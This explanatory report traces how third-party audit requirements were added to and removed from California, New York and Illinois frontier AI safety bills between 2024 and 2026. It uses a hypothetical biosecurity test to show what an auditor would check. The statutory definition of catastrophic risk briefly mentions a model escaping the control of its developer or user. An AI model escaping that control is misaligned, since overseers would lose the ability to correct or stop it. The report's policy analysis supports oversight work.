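# Why third-party audit requirements were removed from US state frontier AI bills

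## What would a third-party audit of an AI developer check?

A third-party audit of an AI developer is a check by an independent body on whether the company has met stated safety duties, and it ends in a signed report. Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York wrote annual audits of this kind into bills aimed at the companies that build the most powerful AI models, but neither state enacted the requirement. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 with the audit clause still in it. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) that December, both without an audit requirement. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026.

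Opponents of the audits argued that no standards existed to audit against, that too few people could do the work, and that it would cost too much. The strength of those arguments depends a good deal on what the auditor is supposed to check. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test it had promised to run mostly by reading records. Judging whether that test was good enough to protect the public is harder, because it is a scientific question on which experts may well disagree.

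### The companies and the documents

The three state laws cover the same small group of companies, which they define by training compute and revenue. California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), set the pattern. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York now uses the same two thresholds, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and so does Illinois, according to the same firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

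The heavier duties, including the Illinois audit, apply only to companies that meet both the computing and revenue tests. A start-up could cross the computing threshold with almost no revenue and would have only the lighter duties. A bank of any size that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model has no duties under these laws, because companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains. More companies may be covered in future. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, written after the Illinois signing, puts the number of models above the threshold at "only a handful" and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies may be smaller,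 since one company can own several models.

A large frontier developer must publish two kinds of document. The first, the frontier AI framework, explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. (Earlier bills called this a safety and security protocol.) SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, how it protects unreleased models from theft, how it handles safety incidents, and the internal governance that ensures these processes are carried out. The company must follow the framework and review it at least once a year.

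The transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An auditor who worked strictly to these frameworks would have no reason to check whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

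### What separates an audit from other checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of what such an audit could involve. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. The paper argues for auditing, and several of its authors work at organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, but its definitions are still useful. It proposes that audits cover more than the state laws do, including harm to individual users and social effects such as addiction to AI.

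A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find flaws in software or whether it refuses a request for help with a nerve agent. The developer can run the test itself or bring in outsiders. An auditor may rely on such tests and repeat some of them, but also has to find out whether the company ran them when it said it would and whether anybody acted on the results. Brundage and colleagues argue that isolated tests of models cannot settle such questions, since risk also arises from how a company governs itself and secures its hardware, and can arise from a model that the company never releases.

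In a government inspection, public officials use legal powers to check a company, which neither chooses nor pays them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do something close to this when they test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit that work with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. But these tests evaluate models and do not check whether a company kept its safety commitments.

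The California and New York laws rely mainly on the developer's own report. According to a July 2026 client note from the law firm Cooley, those laws generally have developers assess and disclose their own risk management, while Illinois adds independent verification.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company might promise in its framework that, before it releases any new model, outside biologists will spend ten working days trying to get help with a dangerous pathogen from the model, with its safety filters switched off. The biologists would score the answers against a fixed list of steps. If the model gave usable help on more than a fifth of the steps, the company would delay the release until it had added safeguards and repeated the test.

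When the company launches a model, SB 53 requires its transparency report to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework. The company might write that it assessed the model for biological risk in line with its framework, that the model came out below the threshold, and that outside experts took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements on these matters, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But even if the whole summary is true, a reader cannot tell how long the experts had, which version of the model they worked on, or how close the score came to the threshold.

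An auditor would take the promise apart and ask for evidence of each piece:

- the dated test plan and logs, to confirm that ten days of testing took place and ended before the launch;
- a technical identifier for the version the biologists tested and for the version the company released, since a company can go on training a model after the test;
- the complete scores, including any runs missing from the summary;
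- the biologists' contract, and their own report before anyone at the company edited it;
- the record of the release decision, with the name of whoever approved it and the results that person had seen;
- earlier versions of the framework, in case the company moved the threshold after it saw the score.

The auditor would also want to interview the staff who ran the test. Brundage and colleagues list staff interviews and governance records among the things auditors need, along with more sensitive material such as training processes and model internals.

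Suppose the company's papers show that the biologists had their ten days and that the model gave usable help on 14 per cent of the steps, but also that the tested version was five weeks older than the released one and that the company had trained the model further in between. The auditor could then report a deviation, because the company had promised to test the model it was going to release and instead tested an earlier version. The audit report could give the cause (perhaps nobody was responsible for matching tests to final versions) and recommend a remedy. If the versions had matched, the auditor would have reported compliance. The auditor would have had to report that it could not tell whether the company had complied if the logs were missing. None of these findings would establish whether the model is dangerous or safe.

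Such a conclusion is less reliable the more the auditor had to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an auditor did so. At the lower levels the auditor relies on information the company supplies, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception, such as doctored logs. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible, so an audit in the next few years would catch carelessness more reliably than fraud.

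### Three yardsticks

The auditor in the example measured the company against its own framework. Representative Daniel Didech proposed this kind of audit in Illinois. His bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have had an outside auditor report every year on whether a developer had complied with its own protocol. But the company sets the standard in such an audit. If the invented company had promised a two-hour test by its own staff, with a threshold of nine steps in ten, an auditor could have confirmed that it kept this promise and issued a clean report.

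In an audit of compliance with the statute, the auditor checks whether the framework covers every subject the law lists, and whether the company published it, reviewed it yearly, and announced and justified any material change within 30 days. SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with its own framework. Under a law with that wording, the test on the wrong version would breach the statute as well as the company's promise, so the statutory audit includes the audit against the framework. Illinois requires a statutory audit, though lawyers differ on its scope. DLA Piper and Morrison Foerster read it as covering the act's framework requirements, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) describes an audit of the developer's obligations under the whole act.

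A statute modelled on SB 53 still leaves most of the substance to the company. A developer has to describe how it "approaches" setting danger thresholds, but the legislature has not set any. The two-hour test would probably still pass. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but this is a weaker requirement than having to follow them.

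In an audit of adequacy, the auditor would judge whether ten days of testing is long enough, whether a fifth of the steps is the right limit, and whether the filters would stop a determined user. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go this far, measuring companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies and the applicable regulations. The objection about missing standards is strongest against this kind of audit. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Someone would have to set the standard for an audit of adequacy, whereas an audit of compliance already has one in the framework or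 the statute. That existing standard may be a poor one, since a company that promises only "appropriate testing" gives its auditor very little to measure.

An adequacy audit that looked only at a company's safeguards would miss a step the company had promised the public but skipped, even if experts admired the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them, which is a problem for any law built on a yearly report.

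### Describing outside assessors and hiring them

SB 53 mentions outside assessors twice but does not require a company to hire one. A developer must describe in its framework how it approaches "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. It must also state in its transparency report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. On a plain reading, a company could meet the first requirement by writing that it uses third parties when it judges this useful, and the second by writing that none were involved.

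The description is somewhat binding, because the company must comply with its own framework. If the hypothetical developer promised to use outside biologists, it must bring them in. But it can withdraw the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and a cautious legal department may prefer never to make the promise at all.

A duty to hire an auditor takes away the developer's choice of whether to use an outsider, and it gives the outsider a different job. The third parties in SB 53 assess risks and safeguards, which in practice largely means testing models, while an auditor checks whether the company met its obligations. Illinois has both duties. Morrison Foerster lists the use of third-party assessors among the subjects of the framework, and the yearly audit as a separate requirement.

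### The law in December 2026

California and New York require the description, while Illinois requires the audit. California's act has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, applies from January 1, 2027, and Morrison Foerster finds its framework and transparency report requirements identical to California's. The Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, so no developer has yet had to undergo an audit under it. The Illinois law was the only AI law in the United States with such a duty when the law firm DLA Piper reviewed it in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

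Congress could still change this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On November 19, one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve more protective state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Politico report that her new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. That version was still a draft at the start of December. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce an AI safety bill that he withdrew earlier in the year. Keith reports that legislators there are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how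 to handle the conflict of interest that arises when a company picks and pays its own auditor.

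## What audit did California's SB 1047 require, and what happened to it?

SB 1047 would have required every developer of a very large AI model to hire an outside auditor once a year, beginning on January 1, 2026. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The Assembly passed it on August 28, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. This enrolled text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

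SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions of them. Its criteria did not include the developer's revenue, so it covered a slightly different set of companies from the later laws. Its duties also went further than those of SB 53, which mostly requires a developer to publish its safety plans and follow them. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or other harm of similar gravity.

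### The audit clause

The developer would have chosen its own auditor. The bill called for a "third-party auditor" who followed "best practices for auditors" and performed an "independent audit", but it defined none of these terms. An accounting firm, a testing laboratory or a university group might have qualified. The clause did not stop a company from hiring the same firm every year, or a firm that also sold it other services. The bill left rules on auditors' independence to state regulations.

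The auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with the bill's entire section on developers' safety duties. An auditor could have checked some of this from records. The developer would have had to have a written safety and security protocol, follow it as written and review it every year. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and be able to shut down its models.

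Other duties required judgment. The developer had to take "reasonable care" in designing its tests and choosing its safeguards, and it could not release a model if an unreasonable risk remained. An auditor could hardly report on compliance with those duties without deciding whether the tests and safeguards were good enough, so the compliance audit described in the bill would partly have been an audit of adequacy. The hypothetical company that promised only a two-hour test by its own staff might well have failed that audit.

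Several of the bill's provisions were meant to make the auditor's work easier. A developer's protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, which would have ruled out a bare promise of "appropriate testing". Before releasing a model, the developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, as far as reasonably possible. The auditor had a right to see the unredacted materials needed for the job.

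The auditor's report had to include:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any instances of noncompliance the auditor had found, with recommendations for improving the company's compliance processes;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company had named senior staff to be responsible for compliance and given them real authority;
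- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The bill required the developer to keep the full report for as long as the model remained available for commercial or public use, plus five years. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information already confidential by law. The Attorney General could request the full report, but the public could not then have obtained it through a records request, because the bill exempted it from California's Public Records Act.

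An auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in the report risked a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The penalty provision is untidily drafted. It cites the paragraph about publishing the report, although the ban on misrepresentation is in the next paragraph, and it ties the $50,000 limit to a section about operators of computing clusters. A dishonest auditor would probably still have faced a penalty, because the same provision also penalised auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke other parts of the audit clause.

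A developer that only skipped its audit faced less serious consequences. For a first violation, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. But this penalty applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, which a missed audit would seldom have done. The more realistic remedy was a court order requiring the company to hire an auditor.

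The bill would have required self-reporting as well as an audit. Each year the company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General, explaining how they had verified it and giving contact details for any outsiders the company had relied on. The Attorney General could then have compared the company's account with the auditor's.

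### The Board of Frontier Models

The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules for the audits by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, "to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process". These rules could have defined the best practices that auditors were supposed to follow. They needed approval from the Board of Frontier Models, a new body inside the agency, to take effect.

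The board would have had nine members. The governor would have appointed five, with Senate confirmation: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the other two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

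SB 1047 required a state agency to write standards for the audits by a set deadline, which bears on the later complaint that an auditor would have had none to work from. The agency had to consult industry, academics and the open-source community, and take account of relevant standards elsewhere. At a minimum, its audit rules had to be consistent with guidance from two federal bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

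The arrangement had gaps, though. Audits were to begin a year before the rules were due, so in 2026 an auditor would have had only the statute and general professional practice to go on. The binding rules also concerned the process of auditing. For the harder question of what a developer must do to keep risks reasonable, the agency would have issued guidance, again with the board's approval, and developers had only to "consider" it. An auditor might have known exactly how to gather evidence and still have had to decide alone whether ten days of testing was enough. (The clause even sent auditors to the wrong subdivision for their rules, one about computing thresholds, which looks like a numbering error.)

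The objection that standards were missing would have had some merit for the first SB 1047 audits, but less once the agency had issued its rules. The veto ended both the plan to write those rules and the requirement to hire an auditor.

### How the clause changed during 2024

SB 1047 initially proposed a state regulator, not a mandatory outside audit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing on April 2, describes a plan for a state entity to oversee development of powerful models. By early June, the bill had this entity, the Frontier Model Division, run an optional accreditation scheme under which approved third parties could certify that developers followed the division's standards. Developers themselves had to conduct audits, using third parties only "as appropriate".

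The Assembly added mandatory audits to the bill. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, describes amendments under which a developer would have to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. The requirement would have applied from January 1, 2028. The committee approved the amended bill 8–0.

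The certificate requirement was stronger than the audit requirement in the enrolled text, because an auditor could have held up a product launch by refusing to issue a certificate. A company would have needed approval from a private, state-accredited auditor. The committee's analysis says the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", which is true in that no state official would have licensed a model, but a developer waiting to launch might not have felt much difference between the auditor's approval and a state license.

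The same amendments added the Board of Frontier Models to the bill, partly because of the audits. The Frontier Model Division would have gained the power to accredit auditors and to change the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted a board above the division to ensure that the division used these powers openly and fairly. At that stage, the board was to have five members.

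The requirement had changed by July 3, after the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9–1. The official digest of the July 3 version, reproduced by the bill-tracking service Plural Policy, describes a yearly independent audit of compliance, still starting in 2028, and does not mention an auditor's certificate. In the enrolled text, too, the auditor reports after the fact and cannot stop a release.

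Tech Policy Press reports that legislators amended the bill again on August 15 after talks with industry. They abolished the Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. They kept the audit requirement and the board, which would have nine members, and transferred the job of writing the rules to the Government Operations Agency.

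The start date for audits became two years earlier in the same period. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), published on August 19, gives January 1, 2028. The August 22 version of the bill has January 1, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*, which compares it with the enrolled text. The date may have changed because the enrolled bill no longer required accredited auditors, so developers did not have to wait for the state to accredit any. But this is a guess, and it does not explain why audits were to start a year before the rules for them were due.

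Legislators gave up the auditor's power to block a release, but they made an optional check mandatory and then required it sooner, while weakening other parts of the bill. The successive drafts therefore did not steadily weaken the audit requirement.

### What supporters and opponents said about the audits

The bill's supporters said very little about audits, at least in the statements printed in the June committee analysis. Two of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, wrote about sensible guardrails and the dangers of highly capable models but did not mention audits. The committee came closest to arguing for an outside check when it opened its analysis with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that their own governance structures were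 not enough.

The opponents did not mention audits either. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, complained of vague or technically infeasible requirements, high compliance costs, harsh penalties and liability for other people's misuse of a model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned that the bill would entrench the largest companies. In the passages printed, the Chamber of Commerce did not extend its complaint about vagueness to the audit, although it is hard to certify compliance with a vague duty.

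The letters appear to address the June 5 text, in which outside audits were still optional. The Chamber of Commerce, for instance, attacks an exemption that the June 18 amendments removed. Opponents' silence on audits therefore doesn't mean they accepted them, and they may have said more once audits became compulsory.

### The veto message

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not use the word "audit" or "auditor". He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, when describing the bill, and did not criticise the board. He did not claim that standards were missing, that auditors were scarce or that audits would cost too much.

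His main objection was to the bill's scope. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The bill partly addressed this by letting the Government Operations Agency change the computing threshold every year. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it.

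Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether an AI system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The audit was presumably one of those standards. But his objection was to which systems all the bill's duties covered, so it would not have applied to an audit requirement aimed at high-risk uses.

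Newsom's remaining objection was about evidence. He would not accept a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. Of his objections, this one is closest to the later argument about standards, because a state that does not yet understand the risks will struggle to say what an auditor should look for. But it can also support audits, because yearly reports on how developers tested their models would have given the state some of the evidence it lacked.

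Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". These statements don't commit him to outside audits, but they are hard to reconcile with a general dislike of checking on developers. Although he had objected to size-based rules, a year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations.

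Commentators stressed different parts of Newsom's veto message. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) took it to be about which models the bill covered, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise reported his concerns about a "false sense of security" and the bill's neglect of high-risk settings. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, but the audit was only one part of the oversight he was defending. Newsom may have had private doubts about audits, but his message is not evidence of them.

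The legislature's interpretation of the veto had the most practical effect. In *SB 53* (2025), published in July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the veto as a response to the problem of regulating before the evidence is clear, and quoted the passage about empirical analysis. By then, a working group Newsom convened after the veto had published its report, and Wiener was trying to put its recommendations into law with a new bill.

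## How did SB 53 gain an audit requirement and then lose it?

SB 53 contained an audit requirement for about seven weeks. An Assembly committee added it on July 16, 2025, with a start date of 2030, and legislators removed it in early September, days before the final votes. The committee said the audit carried out the advice of the experts Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047, but this overstated what the experts had written.

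### What the working group recommended

Newsom announced the working group on the day of the veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on the report's passages on outside checks to justify the audit requirement, and quoted them at length in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for the July 16 hearing.

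The working group wanted outsiders to assess AI models, calling third-party risk assessment "essential for building a more complete evidence base". It argued that transparency is not enough by itself, since a developer can only disclose what it knows. If companies published their safety measures and outsiders verified them, the group expected companies to compete on safety, because everyone would notice a firm that fell short. It also pointed to the energy industry, whose own simulations had predicted serious harm, and thought independent assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage.

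None of the quoted passages proposes that a state require developers to hire an auditor. They are mostly about evaluating risks and less about checking whether a company followed its rules. Their only practical suggestion for states is to draw on the expertise of federal AI institutions for standardised risk evaluations.

A hired auditor also fits poorly with the report's idea of a third party. The report distinguished third parties from developers who test their own models and from "second-party contractors", and it valued third parties for their "lack of commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has both commercial and contractual ties to it. The working group seems to have envisioned a large, varied group of outside researchers (it wrote of thousands of willing people) rather than a single firm under contract.

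Still, the report favoured "third-party verification mechanisms" that would let companies show they followed best practice, and an audit is one such mechanism. The working group probably considered outside assessment essential but left open how to bring it about. One of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, seems to have read the report similarly. Its letter of support named four recommendations that SB 53 put into law, none of which was an audit requirement: published safety protocols, disclosure of risk assessments made before release, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

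### The committee adds an audit

For most of 2025, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0. After the working group reported, Wiener added the rules on safety protocols, transparency reports and incidents. His July 8 text called for developers to describe how they used third parties, but did not require them to use any.

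The Privacy Committee thought this left the bill without a proper check. It wrote that a teacher would not let students "grade their own exams" and expect complete honesty, and that the public should not expect it of developers either. The committee acknowledged complaints that AI auditing was an immature field, but took them as a reason to postpone the audit. It believed governments should help markets grow when they serve the public but ordinary economic forces do not support them. A start date of 2030 would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" four years to prepare.

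This makes some sense, because a firm has little reason to train AI auditors until someone is required to hire them, and a date in a statute gives it a reason. By the same reasoning, deleting the requirement removed an incentive that a further delay would have kept.

The committee also cited New York's RAISE Act, which it believed had passed with an audit requirement. A witness from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) told the hearing that the Act had passed without one. The committee's footnote links to a print of the New York bill labelled "A", so it may have read an earlier version than the one that passed.

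The committee had also added a compulsory audit to one of Wiener's AI bills the year before, when it amended SB 1047 in June 2024. Wiener accepted the new amendments at the start of the hearing, but he did not argue for the audit. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he described SB 53 as a transparency bill and mentioned audits only once, when he told a colleague, "I know there's a disagreement about audits". He added that the Judiciary Committee had discussed the matter the night before.

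CalChamber's Ronak Daylami was the only witness to address the audit directly. She said her members were heavily concerned about it. "Cost aside, no one understands this technology better than our own developers", she said, and she argued that a "cottage industry for auditing" would not make anyone safer. Her argument is a reasonable objection to having an outsider judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. It is weaker against the audit the committee proposed, in which the auditor would mainly check whether the company had kept its own written promises, but nobody at the hearing pointed this out.

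They had openings to do so. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, accepted that the bill would bring transparency but asked whether "we really know" that it would control the risks. Wiener replied that the issues were well understood and the matter urgent, and he did not point to the audit. Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, advised him to spend the next two months settling his differences with the opposition and to make sure that the governor could support the bill. Wiener had already told the committee that he needed the administration on board. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill 9–0. (Later committee papers give the vote as 10–0.)

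The bill's author formally agreed to add the audit requirement, but from the transcript, it seems to have mattered more to the committee than to him.

### What the clause required

From January 1, 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent third-party auditor at least once a year. The bill at that stage defined a "large developer" as a company that had crossed the computing threshold and had annual revenue above $100 million. The auditor would have had to report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety and security protocol over the previous year, any instances of substantial noncompliance, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance.

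The question about clarity was a useful addition because it would have required the auditor to report when a company's promise, such as one to do only "appropriate testing", was too vague to check. SB 1047 had instead addressed this problem by requiring developers to write protocols that an outsider could check.

But the clause did not require auditors to judge whether the protocol was any good, although the committee's commentary before it mentions auditors who could evaluate whether developers use appropriate methods to reduce catastrophic risk. The hypothetical company from earlier, with its two-hour test by its own staff, would have received a clean report as long as it ran the test and described it clearly. The company that tested a version of its model five weeks older than the one it released broke its promise, but an auditor would have had to decide whether the breach was substantial.

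The developer had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The audit team needed at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in foundation model safety. SB 1047 had set no rule about the auditor's staff. Neither bill defined independence or stopped an auditor from selling the developer other services.

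The auditor had to send the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days of finishing the audit. The summary had to present the outcome fairly "in all material respects", a phrase familiar from financial auditing. The developer had to keep the full report for five years, but the clause gave the Attorney General no express right to see it. The Attorney General could share the summaries with the governor, the Legislature and government agencies, but the bill exempted them from public records requests. The findings would otherwise appear only in a yearly state report that combined them and left out the companies' names. Because the bill covered so few companies, readers might have learned little from that report beyond the fact that some unnamed developer had broken its protocol.

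The clause was weaker than the one in SB 1047 on nearly every point:

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as amended in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2030 |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with all the bill's safety duties for developers, including the duty of reasonable care | Substantial compliance with the developer's own protocol, and whether the protocol is clear |
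| Rules for auditors | Binding state regulations, due by 2027 | None beyond the clause itself |
| Expertise of the audit team | Left to "best practices for auditors" | At least one compliance expert and one technical safety expert |
| What the Attorney General receives | A redacted report, and the full report on request | A high-level summary |
| What the public sees | A redacted report | Anonymised and combined findings |
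| How long the developer keeps the report | As long as the model is available, plus five years | Five years |
| Maximum penalty for an auditor | $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, $10 million in total for related violations | $10,000 per violation |

Although its fines were small for large AI developers, SB 53 was stricter than SB 1047 on a developer that skipped its audit. SB 1047 allowed fines only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The July amendments to SB 53 set a fine of up to $100,000 for a knowing violation that put nobody at risk. The limit for an unknowing violation was $10,000, and a developer could avoid that fine for a first violation by fixing the problem within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney General.

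Developers would have had four years' notice of a confidential audit, which would have checked them only against commitments they had written themselves. Even this very light requirement was removed before the final vote.

### When the clause disappeared

The bill still required audits on August 20, when it came before the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, which reviews what bills would cost the state. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarises the July 17 version, including the yearly audits from 2030, the summary for the Attorney General and the $10,000 penalty for auditors.

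That day the committee placed SB 53 on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state more than a set amount. The committee goes through the whole list at one hearing near a legislative deadline, takes no further testimony, and often amends bills without explaining why. On August 29, it took SB 53 off the list and passed it "as amended" by 11 votes to 1, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. The amendments went into the text on September 2, and legislators amended the bill again on the Assembly floor on September 5.

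The cut could have come in either round, but the evidence favours the earlier one. An Assembly floor analysis of the September 2 text, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reuses a paragraph from the July committee analysis that listed six committee additions, the last of which was the audit. The new version raises the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and keeps the first five additions but omits the audit. Someone evidently revised the paragraph to match a changed bill. The omission is good evidence, but not proof, that the September 2 text had no audit requirement, because the analysis contains other errors. It describes a duty from SB 1047 on operators of computing clusters, and it leaves the penalties unspecified although the July amendments had specified them.

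The floor analysis of the September 5 text, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the omission of the audit first among thirteen "recent amendments". The second is the increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million, which the earlier analysis had already reported, so the list must cover both rounds of amendments. It therefore doesn't show whether the audit was removed on September 5 or in the earlier round.

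The most likely explanation is that the Appropriations Committee's amendments removed the audit requirement as the bill came off the suspense file. If so, nobody had a chance to speak for or against the change before it happened.

Cost to the state doesn't explain the Appropriations Committee's cut well. Developers would have paid for the audits, and none was due before 2030. The committee put the Department of Justice's costs at about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mostly for eight new staff to handle incident reports, investigations, publications and enforcement. It gave no separate figure for audits, and reading a few short summaries each year would have added little cost. Someone probably agreed to drop the audit requirement for other reasons, and the agreement took effect through the committee's suspense file.

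### The reasons on the record

The floor amendments had changed the bill so much that the Assembly sent it back to the Privacy Committee for another hearing on September 11. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for that hearing, gives the closest thing to an official reason for removing the audit requirement. It says the bill had been narrowed "To address opposition concerns" and lists the same thirteen changes, with the audit first.

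That phrase confirms that the audit was a concession, but it does not identify the opponents or their concerns about audits. In July, the committee had dealt with the shortage of auditors by allowing four years for the field to grow. In September, it did not explain why four years was no longer enough, nor did it claim that standards were missing or that audits would cost too much.

The hearing added nothing about audits. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener described the recent amendments in some detail, including the new revenue threshold, the simpler disclosures, the yearly review of safety frameworks, the $1 million penalty and the confidential treatment of some risk assessments. He left out the audit, although it was first on the committee's list. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had called third-party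 verification necessary eight weeks earlier, praised the whistleblower protections and CalCompute but did not mention the audit's removal either. Daylami thanked Wiener for his work and referred members to CalChamber's letter for its remaining concerns.

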